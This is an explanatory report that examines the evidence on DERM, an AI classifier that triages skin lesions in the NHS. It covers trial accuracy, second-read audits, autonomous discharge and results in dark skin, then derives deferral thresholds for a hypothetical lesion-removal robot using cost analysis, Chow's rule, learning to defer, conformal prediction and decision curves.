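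DERM analyses the accepted picture with convolutional neural networks, programs that learn visual patterns from many labelled examples. It scores each of seven classes: melanoma, squamous cell carcinoma, basal cell carcinoma, Bowen's disease, actinic keratosis (a rough, sun-damaged patch that can turn into squamous cell carcinoma), atypical naevus (a mole with irregular features) and benign. The scores always add up to 1, according to *Effectiveness of an image analyzing AI-based Digital Health Technology* (Marsden, Morgan and colleagues, 2023), the report of the DERM-003 trial. Each class has its own threshold, and DERM returns the most serious class whose score is above its threshold.

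Suppose a mole scores 0.88 for benign, 0.07 for melanoma and 0.05 for everything else, and the threshold for melanoma is 0.05 (all invented figures). DERM labels it a melanoma because 0.07 is above the threshold, even though the scores make it far more likely to be benign. This rule helps explain why DERM catches most cancers but often gives the wrong diagnosis. Among 318 lesions biopsied in the North West study, DERM's label matched the exact laboratory diagnosis 28.6% of the time, compared with 61.6% for dermatologists. Earnshaw and colleagues worried that a wrong label might sway the next doctor, and suggested that DERM report only "malignant", "premalignant" or "benign".

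The company sets the thresholds to reach a chosen sensitivity. The targets for hospitals in Birmingham and West Suffolk were at least 95% for melanoma and squamous cell carcinoma and 90% for basal cell carcinoma, Bowen's disease and actinic keratosis (Thomas, Hyde and colleagues, 2023, *Real-world post-deployment performance of a novel machine learning-based digital health technology*). Lower thresholds catch more cancers but also flag more benign lesions. The program does not learn from the patients it assesses, so its behaviour changes only when the company installs a new version or alters the thresholds.

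A melanoma score of 0.07 means a 7% chance of melanoma only if the score is calibrated, meaning that about 7% of lesions with that score turn out to be melanomas. The DERM trials measured sensitivity and specificity instead of calibration, which is enough for a program that sorts lesions into classes. A robot whose deferral threshold is a probability of cancer would also need calibrated scores.

The list of classes also has no "none of these" entry, so DERM must divide its score among the listed conditions. It still did fairly well on the 19 rare cancers that Thomas and colleagues recorded, labelling 16 as melanoma or squamous cell carcinoma and three as benign. One of those three was a lymphoma visible on the skin. The other two were melanoma deposits under normal-looking skin, and reviewers later decided that these two should never have gone to DERM.

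In the last step, DERM can discharge a patient only if it has assessed every lesion the GP referred and labelled each one benign. The patient then receives the result with advice to seek help if a lesion changes. If DERM labels any lesion as cancer or pre-cancer, an NHS dermatologist reviews the case remotely and decides what to do.

### Lesions that DERM does not assess

DERM is for adults with no more than three suspicious lesions. It cannot assess lesions under nails, on the palms or soles (acral lesions), on the genitals or on mucosal surfaces such as the inside of the mouth. It also excludes open ulcers, lesions already biopsied, lesions obscured by hair, tattoos or scars, and lesions too big for the lens. The size limit was 15 mm across in the trials and 23 mm in the North West study.

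These rules exclude many patients. NICE found that studies had excluded between 15.6% and 27.4% of lesions because of such characteristics, and the figure was about 25% in the company's own NHS data. Dermatologists working from photographs can assess many of the lesions that DERM cannot. In its economic model, the company assumes that 90% of patients are eligible for this kind of assessment by a dermatologist, but only 81% for assessment by DERM.

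DERM's accuracy figures apply to lesions that are easier to photograph, and people do much of the selecting. In Birmingham and West Suffolk, the staff who took the pictures also decided whether each lesion was suitable. An audit there found that they had taken a few pictures with a lens the company had not approved. A robot working alone would have to detect that a mole sits on an old scar, or that a growth has an ulcerated centre, and nobody has measured how well DERM would do that.

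### Two trials against dermatologists

DERM-003 recruited 572 patients at four NHS trusts from June 2020 to February 2022. Dermatologists chose lesions they considered suspicious, and staff photographed each one with three smartphones. The doctors did not see DERM's results. Of the 585 lesions in the main analysis, histology confirmed 237 as cancers, and doctors diagnosed another 22 cancers by eye.

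DERM-005 recruited 688 people at Chelsea and Westminster Hospital in London from February 2020 to August 2021. Most of the 789 lesions analysed came straight from GPs, without first being selected by a dermatologist, so cancer was much rarer, with 46 basal cell carcinomas, 13 squamous cell carcinomas and 8 melanomas. The study's comparator was teledermatology, in which a dermatologist remotely assesses photographs and the patient's history.

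| Trial | Who or what assessed the lesion | Sensitivity for cancer (95% interval) | Specificity (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DERM-003 | DERM, with iPhone 11 pictures | 96.0% (92.6–98.0) | 45.0% (39.5–50.6) |
| DERM-003 | Clinicians, face to face | 93.8% (90.0–96.3) | 77.4% (72.4–81.8) |
| DERM-005 | DERM, thresholds set for the trial | 91.0% (80.9–96.3) | 83.2% (80.3–85.9) |
| DERM-005 | DERM, thresholds used in hospitals | 94.0% (84.7–98.1) | 73.3% (69.9–76.4) |
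| DERM-005 | Dermatologists, from photographs | 97.0% (88.7–99.5) | 71.9% (68.4–75.1) |

DERM-003 missed its main target, an area under the curve above 0.9 for both squamous and basal cell carcinoma. The area under the curve is the chance that the program scores a randomly chosen cancer of that type higher than a randomly chosen other lesion. DERM achieved between 0.85 and 0.90 on the biopsied lesions, depending on the cancer and the phone. Marsden and colleagues had assumed a true value of 0.98 based on laboratory tests, and conceded that this was perhaps unrealistic for new patients.

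Specificity for cancer also varied by phone, from 41.6% with one iPhone and 45.0% with another to 54.5% with a Samsung. For any two phones, DERM gave the same lesion the same label only 60% to 73% of the time. Small differences in a picture can push a score across a threshold. Hospitals therefore use only approved combinations of phone and lens, and a robot with its own camera would need its own validation.

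In DERM-003, DERM appears slightly more sensitive than the clinicians, but the clinicians' 93.8% counts only the diagnoses they wrote down. They often sent lesions they thought were probably benign for biopsy, which would have found the cancer. DERM-005 made a fairer comparison because it counted what the dermatologists decided to do with each patient. Their sensitivity was 97.0%, compared with 94.0% for DERM, but that gap amounts to two cancers out of 67, far too few to establish a real difference. The 94.0% also comes from an analysis that the researchers added after the trial, using the thresholds then in use at hospitals. With the trial's own thresholds, DERM classified one melanoma as benign.

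NICE concluded that nothing in the two trials suggests DERM is less sensitive than dermatologists, but noted that neither trial tested whether the two are equivalent. The difference in specificity was clearer in DERM-003. Of the benign lesions that dermatologists had already found suspicious, DERM cleared fewer than half, while the clinicians cleared more than three-quarters.

### Lesions that nobody biopsied

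All these figures depend on knowing which lesions were cancer. Histology settles that for lesions that doctors biopsy or remove, but they do not biopsy or remove every lesion that looks harmless. In DERM-003, 188 of the 585 lesions had no histology, and for those the reference diagnosis was one dermatologist's opinion. The clinicians' diagnoses of those lesions were therefore checked against the clinicians' own opinion, which makes the clinicians look more accurate than they were. In DERM-005, only 240 of the 789 lesions had histology.

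If the dermatologist and DERM both mistook a cancer for a benign lesion, it would probably be recorded as a benign lesion that both had correctly cleared. Such errors raise the apparent sensitivity of both, and statistical analysis cannot recover them. Follow-up can find some, but only if the patient comes back and someone links the two visits.

The bias can also work against DERM. In DERM-005, the dermatologists discharged 35 lesions that DERM had flagged as cancer at the hospital thresholds, and nobody followed them up. If just two of the 35 were cancers, the dermatologists would no longer be ahead of DERM, because each would have found 65 of 69 cancers.

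A machine that cut out each lesion intact and sent it for histology would leave no such gaps in the evidence.

### What second readers found

When hospitals first used DERM, a dermatologist checked each discharge it proposed, a safeguard called a second read. Thomas and colleagues published the results from Birmingham and West Suffolk for July 2021 to October 2022, during which Skin Analytics replaced version A of the software with version B. The second readers worked for the company and saw the smartphone pictures and the patient's clinical information. If they disagreed with a discharge, a hospital dermatologist reviewed the case.

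| Hospital and version | Discharges DERM proposed | Overturned by the second reader | Of those, discharged by the hospital dermatologist | Cancers among those overturned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birmingham, A | 1,393 | 502 (36%) | 197 | 11 |
| West Suffolk, A | 168 | 81 (48%) | 9 | 1 |
| Birmingham, B | 1,486 | 588 (40%) | 232 | 0 |
| West Suffolk, B | 297 | 146 (49%) | 38 | 0 |

An overturn rate of 40% to 50% is not an error rate, because the second reader could not touch the lesion or question the patient, and had little reason to take a risk when a colleague could look again. Of the 1,317 overturned cases, hospital dermatologists later discharged more than a third, and only 12 (0.9%) proved to be cancer. NIHR ARC KSS's *Evaluation of Deep Ensemble for the Recognition of Malignancy (DERM)*, commissioned by the health department, found a similar pattern at four sites, where second readers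 overturned 36% of proposed discharges. Seven of those 754 cases were cancers, mostly low-risk basal cell carcinomas.

The overturns also do not establish that DERM is safe. Second readers agreed with the other 2,027 proposed discharges in Birmingham and West Suffolk. Those patients generally had no biopsy, so a cancer that both DERM and the second reader missed would be found only if the patient returned. None had returned with cancer by the time of the study, but some had left the pathway only months earlier.

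Thomas and colleagues, some of whom worked for Skin Analytics, concluded that the evidence was sufficient to drop the second read for low-risk lesions. Anderson, Lo and Guitera (2024) disagreed in a commentary on *Real-world post-deployment performance of a novel machine learning-based digital health technology*. They pointed out that DERM had not assessed 24.7% of the 14,500 referrals, and that the study did not report how many were left out for each reason. If ambiguous lesions were more likely to be left out, DERM would look better than it is.

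Their more damaging objection is to version B's record of no cancers in 1,783 proposed discharges. When version B arrived, the share of all referrals with a recorded cancer fell from 15.9% to 8.0% in Birmingham and from 15.5% to 9.6% in West Suffolk. New software cannot halve the amount of cancer in the population, and Anderson and colleagues suspected that many patients were still waiting for a biopsy or its result when the researchers closed the dataset. Version B's record may therefore partly reflect cancers that had not yet been diagnosed.

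They also criticised how the study calculated specificity. The published range of 70.1% to 73.4% for version B covers only benign lesions and leaves out atypical naevi, which are among the hardest to distinguish from melanoma. In Birmingham, DERM labelled only 78 of 193 atypical naevi (40%) as non-malignant. The study also reports version B's specificity for distinguishing cancer from all other lesions, which is lower, at 60.6% and 64.8%.

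The North West study is a more recent check, covering patients seen after November 2024. Dermatologists reviewed 311 of DERM's assessments before any patient was discharged, which led to the discovery of four cancers that DERM had classified as benign: one squamous cell carcinoma and three basal cell carcinomas. That is about 1 in 80, a higher rate than at the earlier sites, though four is a small number. Earnshaw and colleagues concluded that removing human review may be premature.

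Three more cancers, including an invasive melanoma, were among the lesions that DERM had labelled actinic keratosis. DERM had sent these patients to a clinic, so the pathway worked. A robot that froze or scraped off actinic keratoses as minor lesions would have destroyed part of the melanoma. Only DERM's "benign" label could reasonably count as clearance for robotic removal.

DERM's reported sensitivity has also fallen as the number of cases has grown. EADV's *AI software shows significant improvement in skin cancer detection, new study shows* (2023) reported that the latest version had found all 59 melanomas and 189 of 190 cancers. Skin Analytics' *Over 260,000 patients assessed across the UK* gives the company's monitoring data for December 2023 to November 2025, in which sensitivity is 97% for 1,889 melanomas and 98% for 9,742 cancers of all types. These figures are still high, but they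 imply that DERM failed to label roughly 200 known cancers correctly. Some of these patients will still have reached a dermatologist because DERM labelled their lesions precancerous.

### Discharge without a clinician

Chelsea and Westminster began using DERM without a second read in 2024. Its 2026 evaluation covers 8,391 patients at two sites, and 86% of those asked agreed to let the software decide. HealthDay reported that DERM marked 37% of patients for discharge at one site and 32% at the other. After exclusions, it discharged 31% and 25%. Dermatologists working from photographs discharged about another quarter at each site.

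The evaluation estimated that the new pathway saved 2,851 hours of clinicians' time, a 62% gain in capacity. That comparison is with face-to-face appointments, so it combines the effect of DERM with that of teledermatology, which the hospital had introduced in 2017. Between 26% and 29% of patients in the new pathway had a biopsy, compared with 43% of those seen face to face. But the hospital's earlier rate with teledermatology alone was 27%, according to Skin Analytics' page *Autonomous AI in action* (2025). Most of the reduction in biopsies therefore seems to come from assessing photographs first, with or without software. Some of the difference may also reflect which patients are seen face to face, because the NHS still sends people with several suspicious lesions or a history of skin cancer directly to those appointments.

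HealthDay's report omits the most important safety result, the number of missed cancers. False negatives were "rare", and the researchers identified no adverse outcomes within the available follow-up, but the report doesn't give the length of that follow-up. DERM must have discharged between 2,100 and 2,600 people. Many basal cell carcinomas grow slowly, so a patient with a missed one might not return for a year or more. A grant from La Roche-Posay, a skincare brand owned by L'Oréal, partly supported the study. The study's lead researcher, the dermatologist Lucy Thomas, also sits on Skin Analytics' clinical advisory board. These ties make a published count of missed cancers more important, though they don't make the results wrong.

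DERM has been deployed faster than studies of it have been published. In October 2026, Skin Analytics (2026) announced a three-year roll-out across all 18 NHS trusts in South East England, covering a further 9 million people. Twenty-five trusts in England already used DERM, and the company said it had assessed more than 250,000 patients and found more than 25,000 cancers. Its modelling suggests the region could discharge up to a third of urgent referrals before a first outpatient appointment, freeing 13,500 consultant hours a year.

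The company also says DERM correctly rules out skin cancer 99.5% of the time. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *NHS South East rolls out skin cancer AI that discharges patients alone* that this figure comes from the company's own monitoring data. If it is a negative predictive value, 1 in 200 lesions that DERM clears is cancer. At that rate, DERM would have sent home 10 to 13 people with cancer in the Chelsea and Westminster evaluation. Stanciuc also cites a 2024 white paper by the consultancy Edge Health in which DERM correctly ruled out melanoma 99.8% of the time, compared with 98.9% for dermatologists seeing patients in person.

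NICE recommended DERM in May 2025 for three years of conditional use while its maker, Skin Analytics, gathers more evidence. NHS England's response to NICE, *AI based skin lesion analysis technology*, advised hospitals to consider starting with a second read and moving to autonomous use once they trust their local procedures. The potential savings create pressure to make that move. Skin Analytics' *Deploying DERM in NHS Secondary Care* estimates that dropping the second read would save a trust with 10,000 urgent referrals about 900 dermatologist appointments and £60,000.

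### Black and brown skin

Researchers have very little evidence on how well DERM finds cancer in people with dark skin. DERM-003 included five patients with skin types V and VI, the two darkest on the six-point Fitzpatrick scale, and DERM-005 included thirteen. None of them had skin cancer. Fewer than 0.5% of skin cancers diagnosed in the UK are in Black and Asian people, so even a much larger trial would find few cases in people with dark skin.

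The Birmingham and West Suffolk data contain 94 lesions with a final diagnosis in patients with skin types V and VI. DERM correctly referred the one basal cell carcinoma, the one case of Bowen's disease and the one actinic keratosis, but one invasive cancer is too few to establish its sensitivity in this group. NICE also saw more recent company data in which DERM missed no cancers in these patients, but stressed that the data were still limited.

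DERM seems to raise more false alarms in dark skin. It cleared only 39 of the 88 benign lesions in the same set (44%). About two-thirds of the lesions went through version B, so the figure should be roughly 65% if skin tone made no difference. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap, but a different mix of lesions might. If a removal robot had the same gap, people with dark skin would more often be referred instead of getting the treatment they had asked for.

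DERM also cannot be used on the palms, on the soles or under the nails, where melanoma in people with dark skin is more likely to appear. When version A was used in Birmingham, nobody recorded the skin type for 63% of lesions. Clinical experts advised NICE that future studies should measure skin colour with a spectrophotometer instead of relying on the Fitzpatrick scale.

For now, NICE and NHS England want a clinician to review every case involving a patient with black or brown skin. Skin Analytics' platform can automatically send patients with skin types V and VI to a clinician when DERM would otherwise discharge them, which affects about 2% to 4% of patients. A removal robot could follow the same rule, but then it would not be autonomous for these patients.

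### Clearing a lesion for discharge or for surgery

A patient who is mistakenly discharged still has the lesion and can watch it, show it to another doctor and receive a correct diagnosis later, although a delay can be fatal with melanoma. Mistaken removal takes away the visible evidence, but laboratory tests should reveal the mistake within days or weeks if the robot sends intact tissue. This protects the patient better than the chance of a later diagnosis after discharge, but a robot that used a laser or freezing would have no intact tissue to send.

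DERM also does not recognise many of the lesions that people most want removed. The benign types NICE lists are moles, seborrhoeic keratoses, dermatofibromas, solar lentigos (flat brown sun spots) and growths of blood vessels. Skin tags, cysts and warts are not on the list. Clinical experts told NICE that this narrow range was a limitation even for triage, because patients with other conditions may leave the urgent pathway without a diagnosis.

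Hospitals receive the same "benign" result for every type of benign lesion, since the patient goes home in any case. A robot would also need to know the type, because a cyst has to come out with its wall, while a shave is enough for a seborrhoeic keratosis. A correct "benign" result could therefore still lead to the wrong operation.

In the NHS pathway, a false alarm from DERM sends a patient with a benign lesion to a dermatologist, as the GP intended. In a cosmetic clinic, it creates a new referral for someone no doctor was worried about. At DERM-005's specificity of 73.3%, a clinic would refer about 27 of every 100 people with benign lesions. The true figure for ordinary skin growths is unknown because the studies did not include such patients, but it might well be lower, since these growths ought to be easier to recognise than lesions that worried a GP.

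### Other classifiers and whole-body imaging

DERM's results are weak evidence of how well other programs work. Thomas and colleagues cite an analysis of 43 smartphone apps with an average sensitivity for melanoma of only 28%. Marsden and colleagues cite a trial in Australia and Austria in which a phone-based program did significantly worse than specialists, and a Canadian study in which another program identified 6 of 10 melanomas. Moleanalyzer pro, a more established program, helps doctors decide whether to biopsy a pigmented lesion. NICE left it out of its assessment because it is not intended for triage.

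Newer systems are more capable. *Expert Dermatologists Outperform AI Foundation Models in Real-World Skin Cancer Diagnosis* (LaGrego, 2026) reports a study by Anriot and colleagues in which a foundation model, a large model trained on broad data and then adapted to particular tasks, outperformed less experienced clinicians but did not match expert dermatologists. A program at that level might do better than the average GP who removes lesions, but worse than the specialist to whom a robot would refer its doubtful cases.

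Companies are also trying to assess lesions without a dermoscope. In June 2026, Skin Analytics launched DERM Zero, which has a class III CE mark for assessing lesions from an ordinary smartphone photograph without review by a clinician (Skin Analytics, 2026). The launch announcement relied on DERM's record in the NHS, which comes from dermoscopic pictures. Ordinary photographs show less detail, so DERM Zero needs its own accuracy studies. Autoderm, which supplies the skin checker offered by the British pharmacy chain Boots, analyses smartphone photographs for more than 70 conditions, according to its *More than one skin check every minute* (2026). That is a wider range than DERM covers, but Boots uses the checker to direct people to suitable care.

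A removal robot can use dermoscopy because the patient is already in front of it. SquareMind's whole-body imaging robot, Swan, is a closer model for its imaging. DERM assesses only the lesions that someone has pointed out. A dermatologist who examines the whole body may find others, but clinical experts told NICE that the NHS lacks the capacity for such examinations. A robot could photograph the whole body at each visit and so record changes that a single picture cannot show. DERM-005 offers slight evidence that repeat imaging would help. A few patients returned during the trial with the same lesions, and DERM's label changed between visits for only four lesions, all of which doctors then biopsied.

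Photographing every lesion would also produce more false alarms. If a person had 50 benign moles, software with a specificity of 73.3% would flag about 13 of them. Moles that worry nobody are probably easier to clear than those that GPs refer, but a whole-body system would still need a much higher specificity than DERM has shown, or a way to compare each mole with the person's others.

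## Setting the threshold for referral to a clinician

The deferral threshold is the estimated risk of cancer above which the machine passes a case to a clinician. Skin Analytics sets DERM's thresholds to reach a target sensitivity, but that target doesn't account for the consequences of missing a cancer. When a machine removes lesions, those consequences depend heavily on whether any tissue is preserved for laboratory testing.

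### Deriving the threshold

The threshold comes from comparing the expected cost of acting with the expected cost of asking. The comparison uses four quantities:

- p, the probability that this particular lesion is malignant (in the earlier formula for residual cancer risk, p was the share of cancers in a whole clinic)
- L, the loss if the machine treats a cancer as benign
- c, the cost of a clinician's review, including the patient's wait and any needless biopsy
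- s, the share of cancers that the review catches

If the machine acts, the expected cost is pL. If it defers, someone pays c for certain, and the clinician still misses a share 1 − s of the cancers, so the expected cost is c + p(1 − s)L. Deferring is cheaper when pL is greater than c + p(1 − s)L, which simplifies to:

defer when p > c ÷ (sL)

The cost of the removal itself does not affect the threshold, assuming that a clinician who agrees the lesion is benign would remove it in the same way.

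Suppose review catches 90% of cancers (s = 0.9) and the machine destroys lesions with a laser. A missed cancer could grow unnoticed for years, so let L be 1,000 times the cost of a review (c). The threshold is then 1 ÷ 900, or 0.11%. If the machine instead cuts the lesion out whole and sends it to a laboratory, a missed cancer usually means a few weeks' delay and a second operation. With L at 50 times c, the threshold is 1 ÷ 45, or 2.2%. The twentyfold difference comes entirely from keeping the specimen, though the ratios of L to c are illustrative because nobody has measured them.

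The value of s also needs evidence. NICE reports an estimate that a clinician's review would raise DERM's sensitivity from 95% to about 98%. The reviewer would then catch about three of every five cancers that the software missed, making s about 0.6. The thresholds rise to 0.17% and 3.3%, so the machine acts on more lesions when the reviewer is weaker, because a referral that catches fewer cancers is worth less. The sensible response is to improve the review, for instance by examining the patient in person and taking a biopsy when in doubt.

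Prices give a rough check on the ratios. NICE lists £8.20 for a remote review by NHS staff and £17 for one by the company's dermatologist. At £17 a review, setting L = 1,000c puts the loss from a cancer hidden by a laser at £17,000, which seems low for a melanoma. A higher value would lower the threshold for destructive removal to well below 0.11%. However, c should also include the wait, later appointments and needless biopsies, which would raise the threshold again.

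A single L for all cancers is crude too, because a missed melanoma is usually far worse than a missed basal cell carcinoma. A better rule adds up the expected losses:

defer when s × (p₁L₁ + p₂L₂ + …) > c

Each cancer has its own probability and loss (L). For example, a lesion might have a 1% chance of being basal cell carcinoma (L = 50c) and a 0.2% chance of being melanoma (L = 1,000c). The expected loss is 0.5c + 2c = 2.5c, and review by a clinician would avoid 90% of it, or 2.25c. Because this is more than c, the machine should refer the lesion to a clinician, even though the total chance of cancer is only 1.2%.

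### Ten thousand lesions

The next example applies the thresholds to a program with 95% sensitivity, in a clinic where 6% of lesions are malignant, as among urgent NHS referrals. It uses specificities of 42%, which the company assumed for DERM in its economic model, and 73%, which is close to the DERM-005 result.

| Of 10,000 lesions | Specificity 42% | Specificity 73% |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers deferred | 570 | 570 |
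| Benign lesions deferred | 5,452 | 2,538 |
| All deferred | 6,022 (60%) | 3,108 (31%) |
| Benign lesions cleared | 3,948 | 6,862 |
| Cancers cleared | 30 | 30 |
| All cleared | 3,978 | 6,892 |
| Residual cancer risk | 0.75% | 0.44% |

Neither version is safe enough for destructive removal. If every cleared lesion had less than a 0.11% chance of being cancer, the expected number of cancers would be at most about 4 among the 3,978 cleared lesions in one group and about 8 among the 6,892 in the other, but each group contains 30.

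With L = 1,000c, it would even be better not to use the program. Sending all 10,000 patients to a clinician costs 10,000 reviews plus the 60 cancers that clinicians miss, or 70,000c in total. With the program at 73% specificity, there are only 3,108 reviews, but clinicians miss 57 of the deferred cancers and the machine destroys another 30, for a total of about 90,000c. With L = 50c, the program is better, at about 7,500c compared with 13,000c without it. The program is worth using as long as a missed cancer costs less than about 255 reviews at 73% specificity, or about 147 at 42%.

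Both residual risks are well below the 2.2% threshold for lesions that go to the laboratory, and below the 2.8% of lesions that GPs in the MiSTIC trial wrongly called benign. But an average below the threshold does not prove that every cleared lesion is. Of the 6,892 cleared lesions, 6,392 might each have a 0.1% chance of cancer and the other 500 a 4.7% chance. That would also give about 30 cancers and an average of 0.44%, yet the machine should have deferred all 500. To find such a group, researchers would have to sort the cleared lesions by score, type and body site and check each group against histology.

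### Chow's rule

The idea of a classifier that may decline to answer goes back to C. K. Chow's work on character recognition in 1957. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the two-class form of what is now known as Chow's rule. If a wrong answer costs 1 and declining to answer costs c, which is less than a half, the best policy is:

- answer "malignant" if p > 1 − c
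- decline if p lies between c and 1 − c
- answer "benign" if p < c

A removal robot needs only the lower boundary, because it refers the obvious cancers as well as the doubtful cases. If the clinician never misses a cancer (s = 1) and a missed cancer is assigned a loss of 1, the threshold derived above equals this lower boundary.

Under Chow's rule, a robot needs precise risk estimates only near its threshold. With a threshold of 2.2%, it must distinguish a 1% risk from a 3% risk, but not 30% from 60%, because it would refer both of those lesions to a clinician. With a threshold of 0.11%, it must distinguish 0.1% from 0.2%, and cancers are so rare at that level that checking the estimates would take thousands of lesions.

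*Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) objects that Chow's rule is optimal only if the probabilities are exactly right, which they never are in practice, and that the costs are usually unknown too. One alternative it describes is to cap the share of cases the system may reject and minimise errors within that cap. This would suit a clinic with a fixed number of appointments, but the machine would then operate on riskier lesions whenever the dermatologists were busy, which is hard to defend.

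Many experiments on skin images use a rule related to Chow's, which defers the cases the program is least certain about. *Causal Uncertainty-Decomposed Ensemble Learning for Confounding-Aware Skin Cancer Detection in Dermoscopic Images* (Khan and Ahmad, 2026) tested one such rule on ISIC 2019, a public collection of 25,331 dermoscopic images in eight categories. Deferring the most uncertain 10% raised accuracy on the rest from 89.7% to 93.2%, and the program missed a smaller share of the melanomas and other cancers among the cases it kept. These accuracies are averages across diagnoses, but if they were simple shares of images, the program's errors would fall from 10.3 to 6.1 per 100 original images, so about six in ten errors would remain among the cases it kept.

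Uncertainty also differs from risk. A program may be unsure whether a growth is a seborrhoeic keratosis or a dermatofibroma, both harmless, yet confidently mistake a melanoma for a mole.

### Learning to defer

So far s has been a single number, but clinicians recognise some lesions much better than others. Learning to defer, a framework introduced in 2018, estimates for each case whether the human or the machine is more likely to be right. The training data include the image, the true diagnosis and the answer that a human expert gave, mistakes included. The system learns a classifier, which names a diagnosis, and a rejector r, which equals 1 if the case goes to the expert and 0 if it does not. Verma and Nalisnick (2022), in *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers*, give the quantity that training should minimise, averaged over all cases:

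(1 − r) × machine's error + r × expert's error

If each wrong answer, whether from the machine or the clinician, counts as 1 and each right answer as 0, the best referral rule sends a case to the clinician whenever the clinician is at least as likely to be right as the machine's most likely diagnosis.

Standard training methods cannot minimise this quantity directly, because it jumps between 0 and 1, so they need a smooth substitute. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) provides one that handles more than two diagnoses and, in theory, still leads to the best rejector. Verma and Nalisnick then noticed that a model trained with it can estimate the expert's chance of being right at above 100%, as happened for 39.4% of the test images in an experiment with small everyday photographs. Their own version trains a separate yes-or-no classifier for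 each diagnosis and another for whether the expert will be right.

They tested both versions on HAM10000, a set of 10,015 dermoscopic images covering seven kinds of lesion. On a measure of the gap between the expert's predicted and actual errors, the new version scored 8.0 and the old one 26.7. But the expert was another neural network, whose mistakes may not resemble a dermatologist's. It received extra information, such as the patient's age, and was right 74% of the time.

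Most studies of learning to defer use simulated experts. Sun, Strong and Noble (2026), in *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data*, describe their study as the first to use medical images with real readers' answers. It used 324 chest X-rays, each read by several radiologists, whose answers the researchers pooled into one composite reader. The AI alone was right 92.0% of the time and the radiologists 91.9%. Standard learning to defer did no better than the AI alone, at 92.0%. A version that could also send a case to a radiologist together with the AI's opinion reached 97.5% while deferring 38% of cases.

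That improvement is large, but the best-performing rejectors did not use the image. One that was given only the condition in question did as well as any, so it had apparently learned who was better at which condition. A skin robot could not use this method directly, because it has to work out the type of lesion for itself.

The standard loss is also wrong for a removal robot because it penalizes calling a melanoma a mole no more than the reverse, and it includes no penalty for using the expert's time. Putting L and c into the loss instead gives the threshold derived above, with a separate s for each lesion.

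If clinicians often fail to recognise melanomas without pigment, a system trained in this way would estimate a low s for such lesions and would not refer them, even though a biopsy would have found the cancer. The training data should therefore record the clinician's conclusion after any biopsy they would order, instead of a first impression from a photograph.

### Conformal prediction and guarantees for cleared lesions

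Conformal prediction turns a classifier's output into a set of possible diagnoses that contains the true one with a guaranteed frequency. *CutisAI* (2026), which describes a skin-lesion system, uses a common form of the method. The developers set aside calibration lesions, whose diagnoses they know and which they did not use for training. For each of these they compute:

score = 1 − the probability the classifier gave to the true diagnosis

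They then find the value q that about 90% of the scores do not exceed. For a new lesion, the set includes every diagnosis whose score would be q or less. Suppose q is 0.85 and the classifier gives a lesion an 80% chance of being a seborrhoeic keratosis, 17% of melanoma and 3% of something else. The scores are 0.20, 0.83 and 0.97, so the set contains seborrhoeic keratosis and melanoma. A robot that operated only when every diagnosis in the set was benign would defer. The guarantee is:

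P(the set contains the true diagnosis) ≥ 1 − α

with α = 0.1 in this example. It holds however poor the classifier is, though a poor one produces large sets. The main assumption is exchangeability, which means roughly that new lesions come from the same mix as the calibration lesions.

Conformal prediction guarantees coverage on average across all lesions, not for each diagnosis. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker, 2025) tested the method on HAM10000 with 500 calibration images. Overall, the sets contained the true diagnosis as often as promised, but they did so more often than promised for moles and less often for every other class, including melanoma. Moles are so common that their high coverage can offset the shortfall in the other classes. When the researchers grouped the seven diagnoses into benign and malignant, most sets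 contained both and so gave no guidance.

They also warn against acting only on sets with a single diagnosis, because the guarantee does not cover those cases separately. In their extreme example with two classes, a program answers "benign or malignant" for 90% of lesions and gives a single, wrong diagnosis for the other 10%. This program still meets a 90% guarantee, even though all its single diagnoses are wrong.

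The calibration lesions cause further problems. *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) points out that the usual guarantee is an average over all the calibration sets a hospital might have drawn. The hospital has only one, and an unlucky draw can mean poor coverage for every later patient. Disagreement between experts can also reduce coverage. *Conformal prediction under ambiguous ground truth* (2023) found that, for images of skin conditions, calibrating to the experts' majority diagnosis gave 62% coverage of the full range of their opinions, against a target of 73%. Correcting this raised the average set size from 2.66 to 4.57 conditions.

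For a removal robot, a more useful guarantee covers only the lesions on which it acts. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) studies one of this kind:

P(the prediction is wrong, given that its confidence is above θ) ≤ α

If the prediction is "benign", the left-hand side is the residual cancer risk. The algorithm picks the lowest confidence limit θ that satisfies the condition. A stricter limit does not always lower the error rate, because it can remove more correct predictions than wrong ones, and this complicates the mathematics. Zitnik Lab's *Act or Defer* takes a similar approach. It controls the expected share of errors among the patients selected for action, because errors can concentrate in that group even when average accuracy is high.

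The closest test of this idea comes from breast screening. In *TRUST*, Shafie, Hamilton and colleagues (2026) trained a program to dismiss mammograms that are clearly free of cancer. During training, they kept recalculating the dismissal threshold and penalised the program when a cancer case fell close to it. They then calculated a 99% upper confidence bound on the cancer rate among dismissed cases. When they required the program to catch 95% or 98% of cancers, it could dismiss only 13% to 22% of cases across two datasets.

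In the worked example, such a bound is about 1.1% for the 3,978 cleared lesions and 0.7% for the 6,892, both still below 2.2%. The calculation assumes independent cases, so Shafie and colleagues counted each screening examination once, however many images it had. A skin study would similarly need to account for several moles coming from one person. The bound describes the cleared group as a whole, so it would not reveal the 500 high-risk lesions in the earlier example.

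### Decision curves

A decision curve shows whether a program does more good than simple policies such as referring everyone, across a range of thresholds. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, define the vertical axis as:

net benefit = sensitivity × prevalence − (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence) × w

Prevalence is the share of lesions that are malignant, and w is the odds at the threshold, or threshold ÷ (1 − threshold). At a threshold of 5%, w is 1/19, so missing one cancer is as bad as 19 unnecessary interventions. The formula's result is measured in cancers found, after a deduction for false alarms. The table applies the formula to the 10,000 lesions above.

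| Policy | Net benefit at a 0.11% threshold | Net benefit at a 2.2% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Refer everyone | 590 | 386 |
| Program with 42% specificity | 564 | 446 |
| Program with 73% specificity | 567 | 512 |

As in the cost comparison, referring everyone is best if the machine destroys the tissue, and using the program with 73% specificity is best if the tissue goes to the laboratory. The formula assumes that the program's sensitivity and specificity are correct for these patients. A decision curve also does not show which threshold is right.

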